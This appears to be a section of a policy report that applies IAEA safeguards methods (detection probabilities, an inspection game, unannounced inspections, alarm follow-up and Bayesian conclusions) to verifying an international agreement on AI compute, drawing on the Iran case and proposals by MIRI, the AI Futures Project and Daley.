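States with the same detection target can receive very different amounts of inspection. Suppose one State has a million registered chips and another has 100,000, and the parties want a 90% chance of detecting 1,000 missing chips in either. Inspectors need about 2,300 random checks in the larger State and 230 in the smaller one. If they made 230 in both, their chance of detection in the larger State would be only 21%. An agreement between the United States and China would have to decide early whether equal treatment means equal numbers of checks or equal chances of detection, because it usually can't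 mean both.

Cooley and Moran argue that because poor cooperation doesn't change the paths open to a State, it shouldn't change the objectives or targets, though inspectors may have to do more work to meet them. If a State's records are unreliable, inspectors might need to open 500 servers to learn what they could learn elsewhere from 200. The State would then get more inspections because of a practical obstacle it could remove, rather than because of a judgement about its motives.

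Targets can still differ between States for other reasons. Cooley and Moran give the example of a State for which the IAEA has already concluded that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use. For that State, the agency might accept a lower chance of detecting the diversion of spent fuel, or a longer delay before detecting it. No State has an equivalent record for AI compute, so an Inspectorate would have little basis for such exceptions in its first years.

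Publishing more about performance would help States judge whether the treatment was fair. The IAEA used to report how often it had met its inspection goals. In 2000, according to the Washington research institute FDD (2017), the agency fully met its quantity goal at 88% of the 276 facilities with direct-use material and partly met it at another 7%. These figures describe completed inspection work at declared facilities, so they don't measure coverage. Bytchkov and Cooley complain that the agency's annual report now contains too little detail for member States to tell whether inspections were effective.

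If the Inspectorate published its coverage of each route, though, the State could see which route had the least coverage and use it. The Inspectorate could instead publish the common targets and the method, and keep the results for each route confidential.

### Inspection as a game

The 85% target in the example was arbitrary. One way to choose a better number is to ask what would deter the State from cheating. According to NTI's *IAEA Safeguards*, the formal objective of nuclear safeguards includes deterring diversion "by the risk of early detection".

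Listner and colleagues model this as a game between the State and the Inspectorate, which is the third stage of their method after listing and ranking the paths. The State can comply or take any path $i$. The Inspectorate chooses a combination of technical objectives to pursue. Each outcome has a payoff for both players, with the State's first:

| | No alarm | Alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **State complies** | $0,\; 0$ | $-f,\; -e$ |
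| **State takes path $i$** | $d_i,\; -c$ | $-b,\; -a$ |

The State gains $d_i$ if it succeeds, loses $b$ if inspectors catch it, and loses a smaller amount $f$ if they accuse it falsely. For the Inspectorate, a missed violation is the worst outcome ($c$), followed by a detected violation ($a$) and a false alarm ($e$). Analysts can choose any values that keep this order.

Neither player knows in advance whether there will be an alarm, so each compares average payoffs. If inspectors miss path $i$ with probability $\beta$, the State can expect

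$$d_i\beta - b(1-\beta)$$

from taking that path, and $-f\alpha$ from complying, where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm probability. The Inspectorate can expect $-c\beta - a(1-\beta)$ if the State violates and $-e\alpha$ if it complies.

A computer then finds a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies such that neither player could do better by changing its own strategy alone. If $H_2^*$ is the Inspectorate's expected payoff at that point and $c$ equals 1, Listner and colleagues define effectiveness as

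$$E = 100\% + H_2^*.$$

The score is zero if the State violates and inspectors have no chance of noticing, and 100% if the State complies and there are no false alarms. Analysts can repeat the calculation with different spending limits to look for the cheapest inspection plan that reaches a given score.

### How much detection would deter the State

These payoffs imply a minimum detection probability. The State prefers to comply if

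$$-f\alpha \ge d(1-p) - bp,$$

where $p = 1-\beta$ is the chance of detecting the path. The right-hand side equals $d - (d+b)p$, so moving the terms around gives

$$p \ge \frac{d + f\alpha}{d + b}.$$

Suppose the gain from success is 1 and a compliant State loses an average of 0.01 from false alarms, for instance because $f$ is 0.2 and $\alpha$ is 5%. If the loss from being caught equals the gain from success ($b = 1$), inspectors need a detection probability of 1.01/2, or 50.5%. If the loss is only a quarter of the gain ($b = 0.25$), they need 1.01/1.25, or 81%.

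False alarms raise the requirement because they make compliance less attractive. If $\alpha$ were 50%, the two figures would rise to 55% and 88%. An Inspectorate that lowers its alarm level to catch more violations therefore has to check that it isn't also punishing States that comply.

The gain differs between routes. Listner and colleagues calculate it from the attractiveness scores by dividing the length of the shortest path by the length of the path in question, so $d_i = l_1/l_i$. In the example, misuse is the shortest route and has a gain of 1, while diversion is seven times as long and has a gain of one-seventh.

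| Route | Gain | Detection needed, $b=1$ | Detection needed, $b=0.25$ | Coverage in the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | 1.00 | 50.5% | 81% | 80% |
| Diversion | 0.14 | 13% | 39% | 85% |
| Purchase | 0.11 | 11% | 34% | 70% |
| Manufacture | 0.08 | 9% | 28% | 80% |

With the larger penalty, the inspections deter all four routes. With the smaller one, they narrowly fail to deter misuse. The State could expect 0 from misusing its data centres (0.20 × 1 − 0.80 × 0.25 = 0), which is slightly better than the −0.01 it could expect from complying. It would choose misuse even though purchase has the lowest coverage, so the route least likely to be detected isn't necessarily the one that tempts the State most.

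To deter the State, the Inspectorate therefore needs to improve only the detection of misuse, which would cost $10 million. Spending the other $17 million needed for 85% coverage everywhere wouldn't affect the State's choice.

The effectiveness score changes abruptly around this point. Suppose $a$ is 0.4, $e$ is 0.1, and the Inspectorate has only one inspection plan. At 80% detection of misuse, the State cheats, the Inspectorate's expected payoff is −0.20 − 0.80 × 0.4 = −0.52, and effectiveness is 48%. At 81%, the State complies and effectiveness is 99.5%. This one-point difference in detection is far too small for anyone to measure.

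### Testing the payoffs

The $17 million saving depends on the rule for $d_i$, which is hard to defend for AI compute because the State ends up with the same 100,000 H100e whichever route it takes. A harder route costs more, but that doesn't reduce the value of the resulting compute to a ninth. If the gain were 1 on every route and $b$ were 0.25, each route would need an 81% chance of detection. Misuse, purchase and manufacture would all fall short of that, and the Inspectorate would need the full $27 million.

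The rule also makes each route's gain depend on the other routes. If misuse became impossible, diversion would become the shortest path, and the gain from purchase would rise from 0.11 to 0.78. With $b$ at 0.25, the detection probability needed would rise from 34% to 77%, although nothing about buying chips had changed. Analysts could avoid this by estimating the value of the compute once and subtracting each route's cost from it.

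The penalty is just as uncertain and mostly outside the inspectors' control, because it depends on what other governments would do after an alarm and whether the State believes they would do it. If the State thinks a penalty of 1 has a 50% chance of being carried out, its expected loss is 0.5 and the detection probability needed rises from 50.5% to 67%. Governments that want fewer inspections could make their response more credible.

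Some States might value success so highly that no realistic penalty would match it. If a State thought that secret AI development would bring it a decisive advantage worth ten times the penalty, inspectors would need a 91% chance of detection to deter it. For such a State, inspections would be useful mainly because they might give others time to stop the project.

Timing creates another difficulty, because the payoff table has no entry for a State that inspectors catch after it has succeeded. In the earlier calculation for the purchase route, inspectors detected 70% of attempts, but the parties could stop only 48%. A State that kept its gains in the other 52% of cases and paid the penalty in all 70% would expect

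$$0.52d - 0.70b,$$

which is −0.18 if $d$ and $b$ are both 1. The State would be deterred. If governments punished only the violations they managed to stop, it would expect 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04 and would cheat. Detection that comes too late to stop a training run can still deter the next one, as long as governments act on it.

Listner and colleagues acknowledge that analysts have to supply many of these values and that their influence on the result is very complex. They leave sensitivity tests to future case studies. Until someone runs such tests for AI compute, the deterrence condition is more useful for ruling out inadequate inspections than for justifying cuts. The parties would learn something useful if 40% detection failed for every plausible $b$, but they should be reluctant to rely on 34% because it appears to be enough for one particular $b$ and one rule for $d$.

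### Why inspections should be unpredictable

Suppose that inspectors have a 40% chance of detecting a violation on each of two routes, and that they have one specialist team that can raise the figure to 80% on either. If they always send the team to the same route, the State will take the other and face a 40% chance of detection. If they decide by tossing a coin, and the State can't learn the result before it commits itself, the chance on each route is

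$$0.5 \times 0.80 + 0.5 \times 0.40 = 0.60.$$

If the gain and the penalty are both 1, the State is deterred only when the probability of detection is at least 50.5%. The random plan meets this threshold with the same inspection effort as the fixed plan, which falls short of it.

The coin should be biased if the routes differ. Suppose the team would raise detection of unreported purchases from 30% to 80%, and of unreported manufacture from 50% to 80%. If it works on purchases with probability $x$ and otherwise on manufacture, the chance of detection is $0.30 + 0.50x$ for purchases and $0.80 - 0.30x$ for manufacture. These are equal when $x$ is 0.625, which gives about 61% on both routes. An even split would give only 55% for purchases.

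In Listner and colleagues' method, this randomness comes from the equilibrium, which can be a mixture of inspection plans, each chosen with a given probability. The IAEA already makes some inspections unpredictable. It reports that by 2014 it had short-notice inspection schemes at 46 facilities in 13 States and arrangements for effective unannounced inspections at 50 facilities in 23 States.

The whole benefit depends on secrecy. Suppose that, in the example with two equal routes, the State discovers the team's destination half the time. It will pick the other route whenever it knows, so its average chance of being caught falls from 60% to 50%, which is just too low to deter it. Visa applications or hotel bookings could give the plan away. Cooley and Moran also mention ordinary obstacles to surprise, such as a facility's distance from an international airport. Many data centres are in remote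 places.

Splitting the team between the two routes may be better than sending all of it to one chosen at random. The full team cuts the chance of missing a violation to a third, from 60% to 20%. If half the team multiplies that chance by the square root of a third, as it would if the two halves' checks were equally effective and independent, the chance of a miss on each route is $0.60 \times \sqrt{1/3}$, or about 35%. Detection is then 65% on both routes, compared with 60% under random assignment, and inspectors don't have to keep the assignment secret. Random assignment makes more sense when half a team would achieve very little, for instance because inspectors have only one set of trusted equipment for re-running declared work.

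### The warhead exercise at Ispra

The closest thing to a trial of these methods outside nuclear safeguards is a warhead exercise that Allen and colleagues describe. It took place in November 2014 at the European Commission's research centre in Ispra, Italy, and involved two imaginary States, each with a complete nuclear weapons industry. Specialists had to work out how one of the States might cheat and what inspectors would need to detect.

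The exercise produced no coverage figures because the imaginary treaty came with no agreed inspection measures, so there were no detection probabilities to combine. Allen and colleagues instead used path analysis to find where new measures would help most and to set requirements for the technology. Negotiators of an agreement on AI compute would be in much the same position. They could use path analysis to decide what they need from chip counts or network taps before anyone knows how well these would perform. They would first have to settle, as the participants found, how large a violation inspectors must detect and how quickly.

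Inspectors also need to know what level of activity is normal, because many activities that would be suspicious in a State without nuclear weapons are routine in one that has them. Much the same would apply to AI, since a country with a large AI industry buys chips, builds data centres and hires engineers all the time. A purchase of 5,000 chips might be a strong warning sign in a small country but go unnoticed in the United States or China, where inspectors would need more intrusive access to reach the same detection probability.

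Exemptions also affect how inspectors should divide their effort. Allen and colleagues consider a State whose military plants may legally make weapons material while its civilian plants are under inspection. Such a State has little reason to misuse the civilian plants, so inspectors might not need to inspect them at all. If an agreement on compute exempted military data centres, the State would have little reason to use most of the four routes in the example, because it could run the work in an exempt building. No division of inspectors among the remaining routes would make up for the exemption.

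One of the group's priorities would be harder to apply to AI chips. The participants wanted inspectors to concentrate on the point where warheads are loaded onto missiles and aircraft, since an undeclared warhead can't be deployed without something to carry it. The delivery systems in the exercise were declared, so inspectors would know where to look. Hidden chips need only a building with power and cooling, which a cheating State could leave undeclared.

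## Interpreting alarms and their absence

Each added check gives inspectors another chance to catch a violation, but also another chance to accuse a compliant State. Suppose an Inspectorate runs five independent checks, each with a 5% chance per year of a false alarm. A compliant State has a $0.95^5$, or 77%, chance of getting through a year without a false alarm, and so a 23% chance of at least one. Over ten years, the chance of at least one is 92%.

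If the checks aren't independent, one mistake can set off several of them. A wrong entry in the register might trigger three checks together. The State would then have fewer years with false alarms than it would with independent checks, but the three alarms could look as if they confirmed each other.

To keep the combined rate at 5%, the Inspectorate would have to hold each check to about 1%, which means raising the alarm level. Here is the effect in the earlier chip balance, for a diversion of 100,000 H100e and a standard error of 50,000:

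| Alarm if the gap exceeds | False-alarm probability | Chance of missing the diversion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 H100e | 16% | 16% |
| 82,000 H100e | 5% | 36% |
| 116,000 H100e | 1% | 63% |

Moving the alarm level reduces one error at the expense of the other, whereas better records reduce both.

The Inspectorate could also wait until two of the five checks raise an alarm. A compliant State would then face an accusation in only 2.3% of years. But on the purchase route, inspectors would have to notice both the purchase and the site, so coverage would fall from 70% to 20% (0.40 × 0.50).

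It is usually better to set a low alarm level and treat the first alarm as a reason to ask questions. Suppose inspectors use the 50,000 level and follow up every alarm, and the follow-up confirms 90% of real diversions and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms. They would then have a 0.8% chance of wrongly accusing a compliant State and a 76% chance of catching a real diversion. A single test with a 1% false-alarm rate would have only a 37% chance of catching a real diversion.

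### From an alarm to a response

Suppose that a count finds 400 registered chips absent from a data centre. The follow-up might have five stages:

1. **Clarification.** The State explains where the chips are, for instance by producing repair records.
2. **Further analysis.** Inspectors compare the explanation with other evidence, such as the manufacturer's service records.
3. **Access.** Inspectors ask to visit the repair shop, or the building where they suspect the chips went.
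4. **Finding.** The body that governs the Inspectorate decides whether the State has broken the agreement.
5. **Referral.** That body reports the case to a political body that can impose penalties.

An innocent explanation can end the process at any of the first three stages. At the IAEA, technical staff do the early work and the 35-nation Board of Governors makes the finding.

Iran's case has gone through these stages over many years. Inspectors found traces of uranium at undeclared sites and spent years investigating them, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. In November 2024 the IAEA's Board asked for a full assessment of the open questions, including how far Iran had cooperated. In its response, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA reported on 31 May 2025 that Iran had still not credibly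 explained undeclared material and activities at three locations. The agency assessed that these had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance. (The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding to June 2026, but the Board's later resolution cites the 2025 text.) Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined.

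The Board needed another resolution to report Iran to the Security Council, and passed it on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. That was almost 15 months after the finding, long enough for nearly four of the 117-day training runs in the worked example.

The referral didn't secure a response either. Russia and China had voted against it and can veto any action by the Council. Murphy (2026) reported on 19 November, in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, that inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. By contrast, after the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered it to halt some of its nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when it refused, according to the Arms Control Association.

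An effective response requires detection, a finding that a violation occurred, and action by governments, but a detection probability covers only the first. Suppose that inspectors detect 70% of attempts to obtain undeclared AI compute, the governing body establishes a violation in 80% of those cases, and governments act effectively in half of the established cases. Only 28% of attempts would meet an effective response.

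### What a year without an unresolved alarm supports

If a year ends with no alarm, or with every alarm explained, a violation has become less likely but not impossible. Let $P$ be the prior probability of a violation and $\beta$ the non-detection probability. If inspectors clear up every false alarm, then

$$P(\text{violation} \mid \text{quiet year}) = \frac{P\beta}{P\beta + (1-P)}.$$

With a prior of 20% and coverage of 70%, the result is 0.06/0.86, or 7.0%. With coverage of 58%, the figure for the purchase route with correlated misses, it is 9.6%. The table adds two other priors and the 28% coverage for a State that hides both steps well:

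| Prior | 70% coverage | 58% coverage | 28% coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1.6% | 2.2% | 3.7% |
| 20% | 7.0% | 9.6% | 15.3% |
| 50% | 23% | 30% | 42% |

The coverage has to match the size of the violation in question. The chip balance has only about a 7% chance of detecting a diversion of 10,000 H100e, so a year without an alarm from it would lower a 20% prior probability of such a diversion by less than half a percentage point.

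Inspectors can also clear a real alarm by mistake. If the State persuades them to dismiss one in ten real alarms, coverage falls from 70% to 63%, and a year with no unresolved alarms lowers the 20% prior to 8.5% instead of 7.0%.

The prior is contested because it is a judgement about what a State is likely to do, and because setting it separately for each State would look like discrimination, as with undeclared sites. Bytchkov and Cooley report doubts about whether some factors the IAEA already considers, such as a State's cooperation, are objective, and say it isn't clear how the agency assesses them. A prior based on those factors would attract the same complaint.

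Rival governments would probably start with very different estimates of the probability of a violation. MIRI imagines an objector who says that China always breaks its word. Someone with a prior of 95% would still put the probability of a violation at 85% after a year without an alarm at 70% coverage.

An Inspectorate could avoid this argument by publishing $\beta$ and letting each government apply its own prior. A quiet year multiplies the odds of a violation by $\beta$, whatever the odds were before. A prior of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 0.30 gives 0.3 to 4, which is the 7.0% above.

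Each further quiet year is weaker evidence than the first, because a front company that fooled inspectors last year will probably fool them again. Multiplying by 0.30 again for every further quiet year, which would bring 20% down to 2.2% after two years and 0.06% after five, would be valid only if each year gave inspectors an independent chance of success. In the extreme case, inspectors would catch 70% of possible schemes in the first year and could never catch the other 30%, so the probability would stay at 7.0% however many quiet years followed.

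The earlier model of good and poor concealment falls between these extremes. If inspectors miss a well-hidden violation 72% of the time each year and a poorly hidden one 6% of the time, five years without an alarm lower a 20% prior probability of a violation to 2.4%. Using the average miss rate of 39% and treating the years as independent would give 0.2%. Both calculations assume that a State which complied last year won't start cheating this year.

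### How the IAEA words its conclusions

The IAEA attaches no probability to its yearly conclusions. It says it must first do enough inspection work, evaluate all the relevant information about the State and address every anomaly. If it then has no indication of a safeguards concern, it draws a conclusion whose wording depends on what its inspectors were able to check.

What they can check depends partly on whether the State has accepted the wider access of an additional protocol. These are the forms for States with comprehensive safeguards agreements, with the number of States that received each for 2025, as given in Elbalad News' *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*:

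| Additional protocol | Basis | Conclusion | States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No indication of diversion or of undeclared material or activities | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 |
| Yes | No indication of diversion, but evaluation of undeclared material and activities continues | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 63 |
| No | No indication of diversion | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 32 |

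The first form is called the broader conclusion. To receive it, a State must adopt the protocol and the agency must finish evaluating whether anything is undeclared. The narrower wording leaves open whether the State has undeclared material, so it isn't an accusation. The agency drew no conclusion for another 11 States because they still have an old version of a separate protocol, meant for States with little or no nuclear activity, that restricts what the agency can check.

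The IAEA has used another wording for Iran. The IAEA (2026) records a letter of 29 January 2026 warning Iran that without reports and access the agency wouldn't be able to conclude that there had been no diversion. By 13 November the agency was reporting that it could not reach that conclusion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That statement is neither an all-clear nor a finding that Iran diverted anything.

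An Inspectorate for AI compute could use similar forms. If it could only count chips and check work at declared data centres, it might conclude that "registered chips remained in permitted use". To say the same of all AI chips in the State, it would also need to monitor supply channels and search for undeclared sites. It could also state the size of violation it had looked for and its coverage, for example 60–70% for the purchase of 100,000 H100e. If the State refused access, the Inspectorate should report that it can't reach a conclusion, and governments should not count the absence of an alarm that year as evidence of compliance.

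### Is the remaining risk tolerable?

MIRI expects some chips to escape monitoring under its proposed agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. Its reply to the objection that states would cheat includes a personal guess that these chips would total 10,000 to 500,000 H100e. MIRI expects this number to fall as the chips wear out, though it knows of no good estimate of how fast that happens.

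At the speed assumed in the worked example, even 10,000 H100e would pass the draft agreement's prohibition level of $10^{24}$ operations in about 28 hours, and 500,000 would reach $10^{27}$ in about 23 days. MIRI's judgment that the leakage is tolerable therefore holds only if a serious attempt at superintelligence needs much more compute than the draft prohibits, or if something besides the chip limit holds the project back.

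Among other restraints, MIRI proposes restricting research, partly because early evidence suggests that chip limits would block only about a third of advances in algorithms. Inspectors might place auditors inside AI companies and check that a few hundred critical researchers weren't working on a secret project. MIRI admits that it has no good definition of the research it wants to restrict.

The other restraint is enforcement, which ranges from sanctions to destroying AI infrastructure. MIRI argues that leaders who believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone would accept very intrusive inspections and punish cheating severely. That may be true, but leaders who don't believe this would have less reason to do either.

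Iran's case suggests caution about enforcement by force. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants, but Iran then kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, and The Straits Times reports that it is unclear how much survived. Bombing a suspect data centre could likewise leave inspectors knowing less about where its chips went.

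The AI Futures Project, whose plan would let AI development continue under joint controls, worries more about the agreement collapsing than about a covert project. One member's personal estimate is a 50% chance that the agreement breaks down or degrades significantly within ten years. Another's is about a 20% chance that a covert project overtakes the agreement, or is on track to do so and forces the parties to act. The second member thinks a successful covert project would be slightly worse than collapse, but not by enough to make it the bigger worry.

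If they are roughly right, the parties should count false alarms as part of the risk. Suppose that each year with a false alarm has a 5% chance of destroying the agreement. Five checks that together produce a false alarm in 23% of years would then add about an 11% risk of collapse over ten years. A sixth check with the same false-alarm rate as each of the others would raise the added risk to about 12.5%. It would be worth adding only if it cut the risk from covert projects by a similar amount to this increase, or if inspectors could resolve its false alarms before they became accusations.

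Daley warns that records proving a data centre's compliance can also reveal how quickly a State could mobilise its compute, or which sites do national-security work. A State that fears espionage will restrict access, which leaves more uncertainty about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement can use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which increases the fear of espionage. AI tools for analysing the data improve detection, but they also make it easier to extract secrets. Raising coverage from 70% to 90% could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

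MIRI expects political will to overcome much of this resistance, but Daley doesn't assume as much political will. Daley's lighter agreement only gives each side warning, so missing one training run would matter less than under an agreement meant to prevent superintelligence altogether. The parties might therefore accept lower coverage.

Daley proposes designing checks so that the inspected State can verify what information the checks collect and disclose. Independent teams would also test possible ways to cheat, then publish their conclusions with uncertainty ranges, so that opponents couldn't treat every imaginable evasion as proof that the agreement was unverifiable. Scientists spent two decades on comparable joint tests for the nuclear test-ban treaty. Daley thinks AI will need much shorter cycles, beginning before governments harden their positions.
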